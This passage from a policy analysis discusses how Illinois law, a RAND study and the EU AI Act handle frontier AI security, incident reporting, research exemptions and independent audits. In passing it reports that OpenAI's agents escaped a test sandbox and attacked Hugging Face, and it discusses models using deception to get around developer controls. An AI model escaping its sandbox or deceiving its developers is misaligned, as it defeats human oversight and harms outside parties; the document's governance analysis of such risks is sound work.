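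The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. In Illinois, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered an intelligence service had copied its leading model would not have to tell the state if nobody had been hurt. This is a serious omission, because by the time somebody is hurt it may be too late to do much about the stolen copy.

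Even the escape of OpenAI's agents in July might not have been reportable under this definition. Nobody died or was injured. The most relevant category is a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must not occur in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion for tests did not apply. But OpenAI could dispute that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, since the agents had taken little from Hugging Face's customers.

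The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, but it leaves other legal remedies in place, and a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI could cost a developer much more.

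A developer with poor security still has to meet all these duties. Even if someone steals its weights, it must publish its framework, submit to the audit and avoid misleading the public about the risks.

### How to make security standards binding

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how governments and industries make companies adopt security standards. It covers seven American schemes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The people who set up those schemes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate security.

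The researchers concluded that a successful scheme needs an organisation with enough authority and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it. When any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps appeared. The researchers also advised regulators to match the burden to each company's risk and capacity, and to involve the industry in designing the rules.

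They then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who must comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
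| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The strictest approach would need an act of Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend the operations of those that failed to comply. Its standards would aim to protect models against attacks by foreign states. Under the federal-use approach, the government's only penalty would be to withdraw its authorisation, and if it demanded too much, developers might decide not to apply. An industry body would have even less power over developers, though Mitch and colleagues think companies might follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

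The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried these schemes on AI developers. The researchers think strict government standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter schemes may be justified if the risk is more modest.

The four elements help explain what is wrong with the state laws. Illinois has officials to receive reports, an annual audit to check compliance and penalties to enforce it, but it lets each developer write its own security requirements. The EU does require "adequate" protection for general-purpose models, but it doesn't name the attackers a model must withstand. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply, so the strength of the requirement depends largely on how demanding the code is. If a law doesn't name the attackers, an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without learning whether a foreign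 intelligence service could steal its models.

### Internal testing and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act mostly governs AI that companies sell or put into use. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes prototypes. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this research exemption covers the tests in which AI agents escaped, which would weaken the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

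The argument is fairly strong for OpenAI's unreleased research model. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to the public, because the exemption covers only testing before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt either. OpenAI can reply that it meant to test its agents in a sandbox, and that an accidental escape is not a real-world test. The Act does not clearly settle the question.

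A developer can also lose the exemption by using a model in its own business. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The exception for internal use applies only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. The most capable models automatically fail the last condition. But the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU, so a developer that used its model only in the United States could argue that these rules did not apply.

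The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers should be able to find out what a model can do before they release it. It seems to rest on the assumption that a model can't do much harm to outsiders until somebody sells it, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that this can be wrong. Exempt research must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection.

Illinois avoids this problem by defining a frontier model according to the computing used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it. From 2028, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

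### Auditors and closed systems

Illinois's audit requirement is the only one in any US AI law, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. METR's researchers had no right to such access at OpenAI and depended on the company's goodwill.

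Giving an auditor access creates a security risk. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, who might find it easier to break into the auditor's laptop than the company's servers. The Illinois law therefore lets developers impose security protocols on auditors. Developers can require auditors to work on the premises and keep what they learn confidential, and can restrict them from taking notes and copying or removing material.

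Having the auditor work on the developer's premises protects the documents and still lets the auditor read them. A ban on notes would hinder the audit much more. METR's researchers, for example, could not have analysed OpenAI's transcripts from memory. The law sets no explicit limit on a developer's protocols, but an auditor could argue that a ban on notes denies it the access it needs. The auditor must also describe in its report what information it reviewed, so readers may notice if it saw very little.

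The public will see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but can redact it to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. The state agency and the attorney general can ask for the report, but the developer can make the same redactions in their copy. A developer could therefore hide an embarrassing finding about its defences by calling it a security matter, and the officials who should question this might never see what it removed. It would be better to let a few officials read the full report on the developer's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

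The developer also chooses its auditor, and may prefer a lenient one. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditors, much as Ball proposed for the private bodies that would certify developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement. Under a licensing system, the government could bar an auditor that leaked a developer's secrets or overlooked its violations.
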